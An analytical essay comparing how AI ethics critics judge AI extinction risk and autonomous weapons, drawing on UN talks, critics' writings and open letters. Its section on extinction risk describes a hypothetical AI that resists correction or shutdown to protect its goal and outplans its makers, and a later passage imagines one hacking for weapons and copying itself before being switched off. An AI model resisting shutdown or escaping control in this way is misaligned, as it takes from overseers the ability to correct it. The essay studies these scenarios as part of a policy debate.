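# Why critics of AI extinction scenarios accept warnings about autonomous weapons

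## The two risks and the critics who judge them differently

Two of the gravest warnings about artificial intelligence are that armies will let machines choose whom to attack, and that advanced AI could kill all of humanity, most likely after people have lost control of it. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her studies of bias in facial recognition, treats extinction as a hypothetical harm in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an essay that AIPressRoom reposted. In the same essay, she recommends the ban on autonomous weapons that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long argued for.

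Critics who dismiss AI extinction as speculative but accept warnings about autonomous weapons seem to need a further reason for treating the two differently. When the campaign against these weapons started in 2013, they were largely a forecast, as extinction is now, and supporters of a ban later spread the warning partly through fiction, in the short film *Slaughterbots*. The reason may be that people would deploy the weapons, that we can see concretely how they would kill, or that war and weapons law supply precedents. Choosing between these explanations takes some care with terms, because "autonomous weapon" and "existential risk" both cover more than they seem to.

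### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them killer robots. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article for Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares their autonomy to that of a chess program. Programmers write it and somebody presses "start", but the program then picks the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The weapon needs no awareness or ill will. It doesn't even need AI, since sensors and a fixed description of the target can be enough.

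States have recently come close to the same wording. They negotiate under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. A draft by the convention's expert group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand or if it only damages objects. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, gives much the same wording for the version on which 128 countries agreed.

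One difficulty was how much a person may decide in advance before the weapon stops being autonomous. A transcript of the United Nations talks contains a rough answer. A system falls under the description if people name only a class of objects and the system works out which members to hit, but not if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular enemy formation, since they have then determined the group of targets themselves. None of this amounts to a ban. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will bind anyone.

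A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person finds the target and decides to fire. An air-defence gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is harder to classify. It works autonomously, and the December draft would not exclude it merely because it destroys objects. Russell sets such defences aside because they target missiles, not humans. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that runs the campaign, wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Meaningful human control, as campaigners use the term, requires a person to understand and decide each use of force, not merely approve a machine's output. So a critic who endorses "the ban" need not object to a ship's automatic missile defences.

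Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a person formally makes the decision to attack, cause more confusion. Kenneth Roth, former director of Human Rights Watch, argues in *AI weapons systems are already here* that officers gave only nominal approval to the targets proposed by Israel's Lavender software; one of them spoke of giving each target 20 seconds. Roth complains that the Geneva talks concentrate on fully autonomous weapons and neglect this practice. He may well be right about the morality, but the distinction between the two kinds of system matters when we treat protests as evidence of how critics judge forecasts. Somebody who protests against Lavender is objecting to a tool that an army already uses, so we can infer little from the protest about how that person judges predictions.

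### Extinction risk and its chain of steps

Extinction risk is the claim that advanced AI could kill all of humanity. Many writers call it "existential risk" or "x-risk", though strictly those terms also cover a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose reading "existential risk" as extinction, because the public dispute is mostly about that. They distinguish two pathways. In one, people misuse AI or cause an accident with it, above all by making biological or chemical weapons. Their example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

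The pathway that gets more attention does not require anyone to intend harm. It starts with the difficulty of specifying what we want from a machine. King Midas had this problem when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Whatever goal the system ends up with, staying in operation and acquiring resources will help it reach that goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Next, the system becomes able to improve itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, and its abilities soon far exceed ours. People then notice that it is not doing what they intended and try to correct it or switch it off. The system resists, because a shutdown would defeat its goal. It now plans and persuades so much better than its makers that they cannot regain control, and its goals are incompatible with human survival.

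Each of these steps is open to dispute, and a reader who accepts the first two may still doubt the runaway self-improvement. A reader who doubts all of them can still worry about the misuse pathway, where the danger comes from people with laboratories. Critics who write about "existential risk" do not always say which of the two pathways they reject. Swoboda and colleagues find that those who give the warnings use the terms just as loosely.

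### Who counts as a critic

An AI ethics critic here means a researcher or advocate who studies harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse and who rejects or plays down extinction risk. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are examples. In Scientific American, they write that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Timnit Gebru is another example. She regards the extinction narrative as a diversion by people who are heavily invested in AI companies.

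Ethics critics have no formal membership or common platform, and some people described as ethics critics might reject the label. Doubting that AI will cause extinction does not by itself make someone an ethics critic. Nick Clegg expressed that doubt while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI systems. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) surveyed a wider population of doubters and divided it into denialists, who dismiss the dangers of AI, and sceptics, who accept some danger but question its extent. Ethics critics don't fit well into either class, since they hold that AI is already doing serious damage.

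The definition of a critic does not include support for a weapons ban, so finding out how many critics make both judgements requires checking what they have written and signed. Without a list of critics, there is no total from which to calculate a percentage.

### Three objections to extinction risk

Critics have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and Swoboda and colleagues thought it deserved more rigorous treatment. They took three common lines of argument, wrote each out as premises and a conclusion, and tested the premises. They say they are reconstructing a way of thinking, not attributing every premise to any particular critic. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and helped fund *Slaughterbots*. This doesn't make their verdicts wrong, but it does give him a tie to one side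 of the debate.

The distraction argument is that attention to a speculative future harm takes resources from harms happening now. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and turns legislators' attention there too. The argument then assumes that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. As for legislators, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument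 is largely unsupported, although they concede that some trade-offs are possible. That seems fair on the evidence they had, but steady or growing attention to present harms does not show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

According to the human frailty argument, AI threatens our existence only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance, greed or bad regulation. On this view, we have good reasons to work on those failings anyway, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over. Swoboda and colleagues challenge the premise with a case in which many researchers, working separately and each behaving sensibly, produce results that are dangerous once somebody combines them. If this is not human frailty, the premise is false. If it is, every harm from any technology can be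 traced to human frailty, and the premise is uninformative. They add that one may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most, and that humanity would probably get only one attempt with a superintelligence. They accept that dealing with familiar human limitations would reduce many serious risks, but find the conclusion about where to spend resources unconvincing.

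The checkpoints argument is that even if a hostile superintelligence might one day exist, people could intervene at many steps on the path to catastrophe. They could decline to build it, as Steven Pinker advises. They could also keep control of the energy and chips it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to any checkpoint that comes after the superintelligence is built, because a system much better than us at planning and persuasion could obtain weapons by hacking and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They take the earlier decision, whether to build it at all, more seriously. But people would still have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Much of this reply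 depends on how Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence, but the checkpoints argument accepts that definition. Blake Richards and his co-authors, whose essay is a main source for the argument, treat a ban on autonomous weapons as one of the checkpoints. They hold that if governments were building such weapons and they were capable of mass destruction, we should do everything we can to stop them.

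### Three explanations and what would count against them

Suppose critics judge the two risks differently because autonomous weapons have a human deployer, meaning a person, army or state that decides to use an AI system and can be held responsible for it. An army buys the weapon, an officer launches it, and a court could in principle try somebody. Critics who reason this way should write about governments, manufacturers and accountability when they discuss weapons. They should also take extinction scenarios more seriously when a person is responsible, and so worry more about a terrorist group designing a pathogen with AI than about a machine with goals of its own. And they should care less about autonomous weapons when no person makes the decision, as in the case Russell mentions of a false alarm that sets off automated retaliation.

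Critics may accept warnings about autonomous weapons because the mechanism is concrete. In 2015 Russell could list the parts for an audience of diplomats: a small flying platform, software that tracks people on video, tactical decisions like those programs already made in computer games, and an explosive charge. If so, these critics should also accept other AI dangers that someone can lay out part by part, including a route to extinction, and they should become more receptive when someone fills in the details of a vague scenario.

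Another possible explanation is precedent. Armies have adopted new weapons throughout history, and governments have sometimes agreed to give one up. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons. A critic can reason from such cases that the next weapon will probably come and that a treaty might stop it. If this explains why critics accept warnings about autonomous weapons, they should also accept other forecasts that have precedents, most obviously those about biological weapons made with the help of AI. They should remain unconvinced by a danger without precedent, however well someone describes it.

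These predictions overlap. An engineered pandemic has a human deployer, a fairly concrete mechanism and a history, so a critic who accepts that forecast doesn't help us choose between the explanations, and one who rejects it is a problem for all of them. Cases with only one of these features are more useful. If a government hands over its economy to AI bit by bit, there is clearly a human deployer, but it is far from clear how anyone would die. The explanations may well also work together, or different critics may have different reasons.

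### Why the date of a statement matters

All of this assumes that the critics accepted a forecast, and whether they did depends on when they spoke. Reports of autonomous weapons in combat begin roughly with Libya in 2020, so anyone who supported a ban before then was accepting a forecast. Critics who first supported one later may have been responding to a present harm. Their support would then need little explanation, because the distraction argument is that people should focus on present harms.

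Not everyone expected autonomous weapons soon. Russell recalls that in 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners expected them within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". People who joined the campaign and accepted its estimate were calling for action against something a generation away. Yet Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy document that being far off is among the most common reasons people give for not worrying about superintelligence.

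By 2026 the case for regulation had shifted toward harms already being reported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes what Moffett calls the first reported use against civilians, in July of that year. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, the editors contrast talk of AI doomsday with the people AI weapons are killing now. Support for regulation based on present harms does not show that anyone is willing to accept a forecast.

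The test's 2020 cutoff is imprecise, because automatic air-defence guns are much older, and a critic who first wrote about the weapons in 2023 may have held the same opinion for ten years. For example, Buolamwini's essay comes from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, so the essay alone doesn't show whether she was accepting a forecast or responding to events. A signature on the July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons would be better evidence that a critic had accepted a forecast.

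## What critics have written about both risks

MIT Technology Review published an essay by Buolamwini in October 2023. In it, she opposes building AI into weapons because of the danger to life, and adds that she does not think AI poses an existential risk as a superintelligent agent. She praises the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for addressing fatal uses of AI without claiming that it poses such a risk. The essay may have come too late to show that she accepted a forecast about AI weapons, but few critics have stated their views on both risks so close together.

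For Buolamwini, the two warnings differ in how intelligent the machine has to be. A drone that fires at the wrong person needs very little intelligence, whereas the runaway system in the extinction scenario has to outwit everybody. None of the three explanations includes this difference. If other critics reason as she does, they may doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, and they can accept a warning about weapons without believing that anyone will.

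### Noel Sharkey and the stupid machine

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, made similar arguments long before Buolamwini. In the Guardian article *Robot wars are a reality*, Sharkey (2007) warned that armies were going to hand decisions about life and death to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He expected falling prices to start an arms race and wanted international law to prevent it. A year later, in *The grim reality of robots at war*, Sharkey (2008) again asked for legislation before it was too late.

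Sharkey's main objection to autonomous weapons was that the robots would be incompetent. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) focused on two requirements of the laws of war. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Sharkey thought that robots could do neither. In *Danger, danger* (2009), published in Times Higher Education, he said that the danger came from people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill. He was not worried about super-intelligent Terminators taking over the world.

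In that interview Sharkey described robots that choose whom to kill as the next thing coming, but also said that the danger was "here today". He was clearer in February 2013, when McVeigh reported in the Guardian article *Killer robots must be stopped, say campaigners* that Sharkey expected the weapons within the decade. The campaigners wanted a ban before anyone started production. So Sharkey was accepting a forecast well before 2020.

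In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sharkey said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". He wanted people to work on the inaccuracy and racial prejudice of systems that police forces, courts, employers and airports already use. He said that looking for risks that don't exist yet distracts from these problems.

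Taken literally, that remark would have ruled out his own campaign, which began with a risk that did not exist yet. Perhaps he was judging risks by the evidence for them. After he became aware of the weapons in early 2007, he spent six months reading US Air Force plans, and his 2008 article cites a congressional defence act and a National Research Council report on autonomous vehicles for the navy. If an army says it intends to build something, one can fairly safely predict that it will exist, whereas nobody had published plans to kill everyone. This reading fits the explanation about human deployers. But it is incomplete, because several AI companies said openly that they were trying to build machines with general intelligence, and the extinction scenario doesn't require a plan to kill anybody.

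A simpler explanation may be that Sharkey had a low opinion of AI throughout. In 2009 he warned against mistaking speech and face recognition for true intelligence. Someone who believes this can expect both that armed robots will shoot the wrong people and that no AI will ever take over the world.

A warning about incompetent machines should lose force as the machines improve, and Sharkey at one point seemed to accept this. According to Scientific American, he proposed a ban that would last until autonomous weapons could comply with the rules that protect noncombatants. The magazine gave picking a cow out of a barnyard scene as an example of what computers could not do. By June 2012 a Google network had learned to find cats in images from YouTube. Recognising a cat is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian, so Sharkey had no need to give up his earlier argument. In December of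 that year, in *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*, Sharkey (2012) still called the robots mindless, but he also argued for prohibition because automating death is inhumane, a reason that would still apply if the robots improved.

People outside AI ethics made the same distinction early on. In February 2008 Sharkey told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, that automated military robots "pose a threat to humanity". A blogger agreed with him in The NESS's *I for one welcome our new robotic overlords* (2008). The blogger doubted that robots would take over the world this century, but considered military robots a credible near-term risk, partly because an enemy might get hold of and reprogram them.

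### An existential threat without superintelligence

Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, was an expert adviser to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that works against autonomous weapons. He first set out his view in a March 2015 essay, after Stephen Hawking warned that AI might redesign itself ever faster and supersede us. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a chapter that extends the essay, Bishop agrees with Hawking that there is an existential danger but disagrees about its source.

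Bishop gives three arguments that computers will never match the human mind. The first, his own, starts from the assumption that a robot feels something because it runs the right program. On a fixed input and for a limited time, running the program amounts to passing through a sequence of states, and we can match that sequence to the successive states of any ordinary object, such as a rock. The rock would then have the robot's feelings. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program produces consciousness. The second argument comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined answering questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he did not understand. According to Searle, a computer understands no more than he would. The third comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that mathematicians can see that certain statements are true even though a formal system, and so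 a computer bound by that system, cannot prove them. Bishop acknowledges that Penrose's argument has many critics.

He infers from these arguments that a person working with a computer will always be more powerful than the computer alone. He also sees no reason why a machine without understanding would try to subjugate us unless an engineer had programmed it to, because such a machine can't form goals.

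I don't think this gets him as far as he wants.

The runaway system needs to plan and persuade, but whether it is conscious makes little difference. It doesn't need a goal of its own either, since a badly specified goal from its makers is enough. Bishop himself describes two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until a book about flies cost more than $23 million. The programs understood nothing and still produced a result nobody wanted, although they did not resist when people noticed.

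Bishop worries that this kind of stupidity in weapons could escalate a conflict. He quotes a 2010 newspaper report about machine-gun robots that South Korea had installed along its border with the North, operated by people in a command centre. In 2015 he forecast that if North Korea responded in kind, and both sides gave their robots more autonomy, a minor incursion could turn into a nuclear confrontation before anyone stepped in. This scenario has human deployers, a fairly concrete mechanism and plenty of military history behind it, so all three explanations predict that Bishop would accept it. But he does show that a critic can reject superintelligence and still take seriously the possibility of humanity's end.

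Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues take a similar position in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 extinction statement. They are AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, so they are not ethics critics in the sense used here. They accept that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could kill millions, and they think a flawed system is more likely to do this than a brilliant one. They point out that the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* only had to follow a simple list of conditions.

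These critics call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment. In their view, AI depends on people for its energy and chips, it cannot physically hunt them, and people can decide how it affects the climate. A new kind of danger might not follow the pattern of earlier extinctions. The critics partly allow for this, agreeing that a fully automated economy would end AI's dependence on people, but they expect that to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

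Richards and colleagues also argue that we should predict near-term developments and deliberate about their harms, but that beyond the near term the unknowns multiply so fast that planning becomes impractical. Under this rule, critics could accept a warning about weapons a few years away and reject one about superintelligence. The rule does less to explain why some people joined the weapons campaign when they expected the weapons to be 20 or 30 years away. Richards and colleagues' call to stop autonomous weapons of mass destruction applies once governments are actively building them, so it depends less on prediction.

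### AI Now and weapons already in use

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has published several pieces that focus on military risks rather than hypothetical ones. The most ambitious is *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay by Singh and Vale for the institute's lexicon of AI terms. Singh and Vale want to redefine "existential risk". They say writers usually picture a single event that wipes out humanity, but how much a hazard threatens people also depends on how exposed and vulnerable they are. They argue that AI already creates existential hazards for populations in the Global South by killing people, taking away their livelihoods and damaging their environment.

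Their first example is autonomous weapons, which they say Israel and the United States have used in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa. They write of "(partially)" autonomous weapons and of the error rates of the weapons "and their operators", so they seem to include ordinary drone strikes, in which a person decides to fire. They also cite the United Nations report on Libya, which dates the essay to 2021 or later. They believe these harms have already happened, but they list the terrors of fully autonomous weapons among the dystopian futures of the usual extinction debate.

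Singh and Vale argue that some risks attract attention because they are "sexy", a word they borrow from another researcher. Such risks are easy to visualise, belong to a recognisable academic field, strike suddenly and involve technology. Singh and Vale put superintelligence in this class and complain that the real hazards are neither neat nor sexy. So they find extinction by AI easy to picture, and this makes them more suspicious of it. That fits poorly with the idea that critics accept warnings about autonomous weapons because the mechanism is concrete, although people can picture a robot uprising without having any idea how it would come about.

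In a late 2023 op-ed for The Atlantic, Myers West and Kak of AI Now wrote that existential risks call to mind science-fiction films, while AI is already doing economic and physical damage. One of their examples is the software the Israeli military has used to select targets in Gaza. We can infer little from this example about how they judge forecasts, as with the protests against Lavender.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a focus on "hypothetical and narrow themes" has hidden the military uses of AI most grounded in actual deployment, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They worry that personal data in commercial AI models could contribute to targeting, and suggest keeping such models separate from military systems and personal data. The hypothetical themes may not include extinction, so the paper is stronger evidence that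 they fear military AI than that they dismiss extinction scenarios. In AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, an interview with Khlaaf, the host complains that companies that once championed safety now sell to the military, and mentions that OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in 2024.

All of this is consistent with the distraction argument. Some of these writers may have opposed autonomous weapons for years, but the reasons they have published are about how the weapons are used.

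### Critics who discuss one risk at a time

Several of the best-known critics have given their views on extinction without discussing autonomous weapons in the same piece. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna urge regulators to concentrate on people whom automated systems already hurt. They don't mention autonomous weapons, but this isn't evidence of approval or indifference.

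Timnit Gebru and Hanna opened an April 2024 episode of their institute DAIR's podcast with an April Fool's joke, announcing that AI did threaten humanity after all and that they would devote all their resources to stopping it. Gebru then described the people who warn of extinction and the investors who want to build AI as fast as possible as quarrelling members of one family. She also complained that investors who praise the free market were moving into military AI to collect government money. This complaint is about who profits from military AI, so it doesn't show what she thinks of weapons that choose their own targets.

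Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects to extinction warnings on grounds of fairness. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that some existential arguments imply we should wait until a risk threatens the most privileged people before we consider it big enough. Singh and Vale apply much the same principle to weapons, since the people drones kill are seldom privileged.

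Two other academics who responded to the extinction statement in 2023 gave reasons that resemble two of the three explanations, though neither mentioned weapons. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, wanted a concrete mechanism. He complained to the Science Media Centre that the statement did not indicate how eight billion people would die, and thought its authors should describe a specific path if they saw one. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, focused on the human deployer, objecting that talk of dangerous AI shifts accountability away from the people and organisations that develop it.

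Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at Surrey, did mention weapons. He took the statement to be about malicious or careless people, who might use drug-discovery software to develop chemical weapons or robotic navigation to aim ordinary ones. He considered an AI takeover unlikely with current technology and was concerned about "what we do to each other" with AI. Of all these comments, his comes closest to the deployer explanation. The statement itself contained none of these scenarios. He may have found it more reasonable than Cristianini did because he had supplied a human culprit and a mechanism himself.

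### When the human deployer is a reason for calm

Jai Galliott, a philosopher who worked on military robots, supported both ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the early days, but later changed his mind. We would expect him to firmly support a ban if people reject extinction scenarios because machines have no minds and accept warnings about weapons because humans deploy them. Yet Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, argues that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because programmers and engineers have built it and a commander, a military force and a government have decided to use it. He adds that navies have used automatic guns against missiles for years and nobody objects. He also thinks bans are virtually useless, since the worst armies ignore them.

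Galliott is sure that machines will never think. He mentions that some people appeal to the soul and others argue that certain brain processes cannot be computed. Bishop relies on the second idea. Yet Bishop concludes that mindless robots with guns are terrifying, while Galliott concludes that they are just highly automated equipment that needs sensible regulation. A low opinion of machine intelligence is therefore not enough to make someone accept the warning about weapons.

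Galliott and Bishop disagree about what human involvement achieves. Galliott treats everyone who designed or ordered the weapon as part of the decision to kill, but Bishop expects the weapon to encounter situations that none of those people foresaw. In a later opinion piece, Galliott wrote that robots will never take lethal action entirely outside human control, and that a ban could hold back weapons that limit the damage of war. In *Killer robots maybe not be such bad news in modern warfare*, he similarly complains that Hollywood paranoia could delay life-saving technology.

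A sceptic took this reasoning further in an article for The Conversation, written after Hawking repeated his warning in Cambridge in October 2016. The writer attributes the fear of extinction to science fiction, industry hype and the egos of technology executives. They admit that humans could design AI to kill, but say this would be people killing each other with the tools available, as they always have. The writer ends by recommending that we worry about climate change and weapons of mass destruction instead of "fanciful killer AI robots". A human deployer and a long military history are supposed to explain why critics accept the danger, but this writer uses them as reasons to find it unremarkable.

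The same writer imagines an AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal that mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack, disbelieves the president's order to stand down and ends humanity. The writer does not count this as AI turning on us, because our own incompetence would be at fault. That distinction does not seem reassuring. The writer seems to object more to a story about evil machines than to the possibility that an automated weapon could kill everyone.

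Others tolerated autonomous weapons without taking a position on extinction. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (2015) calls for AI researchers to work on ethical reasoning for military robots, so that policy can be based on experiments. Mind Matters' *Why we can't just ban killer robots* (2019) favours developing the weapons and accuses supporters of a ban of ignoring "behavioral and historical reality".

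### Stated reasons and real ones

Galliott also thought that many people who signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons really feared sentient robots, although they said they feared machines that select and engage targets. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had helped to publish the letter, rejected this in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, an article in The Conversation (Walsh, 2015). He pointed out that the letter did not mention sentience, and argued that even stupid AI would be very bad in a killer robot. The necessary technology, he wrote, could practically be bought in hardware stores. He also cited earlier bans that had worked, such as the one on blinding lasers, and thought it did not matter whether the weapons existed yet, because governments had banned landmines long after armies began laying them.

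Walsh is surely right about the text of the letter, but the text doesn't settle what its signatories felt, and Galliott offered no evidence of that either. Walsh didn't dismiss extinction in his reply, and he accepted that sentient robots like the Terminator would be very bad. We therefore can't count him as a critic who dismisses extinction scenarios but accepts warnings about autonomous weapons.

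People also choose reasons to suit their audience. Sharkey courted press attention and spoke to defence experts, so he had good cause to insist that he was not talking about the Terminator, whatever first alarmed him. An argument from the Geneva Conventions will persuade diplomats more than a sense of horror will. This doesn't mean he was insincere, but we can't tell from his articles whether the legal argument convinced him or whether he found it after he had made up his mind.

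Galliott supported the campaign and then left it. Robots had programmers and commanders throughout, so the existence of human deployers alone can't explain both positions. He must have come to weigh their role differently. He says he came to realise certain things about the human connection, but we have only his later account of why they impressed him. Computerworld later reported that he regretted having contributed to what he now called fearmongering.

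A critic's stated reasons are more useful when we can compare them with the critic's other judgements. If Sharkey believed that nobody should look for risks that don't exist yet, he could not have campaigned as he did in 2007, so that reason must be narrower than it sounds. We can't make this comparison for critics who have written about only one of the risks. Those who have written about both may be unusual, since many of them were campaigners or were replying to one.

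Among the people below, only Sharkey clearly called for a ban before 2020 and also denied that AI is an existential threat. Buolamwini took both positions just as clearly, but in 2023.

| Who | Date | Autonomous weapons | Extinction risk | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | 2007–2013 on weapons, 2023 on extinction | Ban them before production | No threat and no evidence of one | The machines are too stupid to obey the laws of war; future risks distract from present ones |
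| The NESS | 2008 | Credible risk in the near future | Robot takeover unlikely this century | Enemies could capture and reprogram the robots |
| Bishop | 2015, later extended | Deeply concerned | Possible through weapons, not through superintelligence | Machines lack understanding and could escalate a conflict |
| Walsh | 2015 | Ban offensive ones | Does not reject it | Stupid AI is dangerous enough, the parts are available and bans have worked |
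| Galliott | 2015 | Welcome and regulate them | Thinking robots will never exist | Humans are always involved |
| Sceptic in The Conversation | 2016 | "Fanciful" | Hype | Killing with AI is still people killing people |
| Singh and Vale | 2021 or later | Already an existential hazard in the Global South | A distraction in its usual form | Danger depends on who is exposed |
| Richards and colleagues | 2023 | Stop those capable of mass destruction | Extremely unlikely | People can intervene, and distant forecasts are unreliable |
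| Mendez Maldonado, in the Science Media Centre reactions | 2023 | Worried about misuse in targeting | Takeover unlikely with current technology | The danger is what people do to each other |
| Buolamwini | 2023 | Ban them | Not a risk as a superintelligent agent | AI can kill without superintelligence |
| Myers West and Kak | 2023 | Alarmed by target selection in Gaza | Evokes science fiction | Present harms are real |

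## Who signed which open letters

Someone who signs an open letter endorses a particular demand on a particular date, so signatures are evidence of what critics were willing to support as well as what they argued. Five letters are relevant to the risks of autonomous weapons and extinction. Researchers and company founders signed three about weapons between 2015 and 2018, before the reports from Libya, and each contained a forecast. The other two, both from 2023, were a request to pause AI training and a one-sentence warning about extinction.

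### Three letters about weapons

According to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), the first letter was Stuart Russell's idea and the Future of Life Institute organised it. Russell and Toby Walsh presented it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They predicted that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". The proposed ban did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, and Walsh wrote soon afterwards that the signatories had nothing against defensive weapons.

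*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people as signatories at the launch. A later copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 20,171 signatures, about one in seven from researchers in the field.

All three explanations for accepting the warning have some basis in this letter. The signatories expected terrorists, dictators and warlords to get hold of the weapons. They described armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria, and they cited the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers. A signature doesn't show which of these persuaded the signatory. The signatories also wrote that AI researchers don't want others to tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash against it, a reason that has little to do with the three explanations.

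Walsh organised the second letter, which founders of AI and robotics companies addressed to the members of the CCW in August 2017. The treaty's expert group had just cancelled its first meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, counts 116 founders from 26 countries, and UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* later gives 137 from 28. The press release describes a call for a ban, but the word "ban" doesn't occur in the letter, which the institute published as *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The letter asks governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", so a founder who preferred regulation to a ban could have signed it.

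The third letter grew out of a dispute at Google. Under Project Maven, the Pentagon was using machine learning to label objects in drone footage for human analysts, and more than 3,100 Google employees objected to the company's involvement. In May 2018 ICRAC, the group that Bishop advised, published a letter of support from academics. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* names Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani among the letter's authors and reports more than 90 signatories at its release. By 25 June there were 1,179.

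ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* asked Google to end the Maven contract, stay out of military technology, keep users' personal data out of military operations and support efforts to ban autonomous weapons. Google published AI principles on 7 June. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* (Casilli, 2018) noted that the company promised not to develop AI weapons but would still work with the military.

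The Maven letter starts from present harms. The academics objected to American drone strikes on people whose behaviour merely fitted a pattern in surveillance footage, and to counting all adult men as militants. They then predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to drop human review. Signing this letter therefore required less confidence in a prediction than signing the 2015 letter did.

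### The pause letter and the extinction statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Over 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, had signed by 29 March (Kahn, 2023), and the total has since reached 31,810. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". It asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation and develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, but it also raised concerns about propaganda and jobs.

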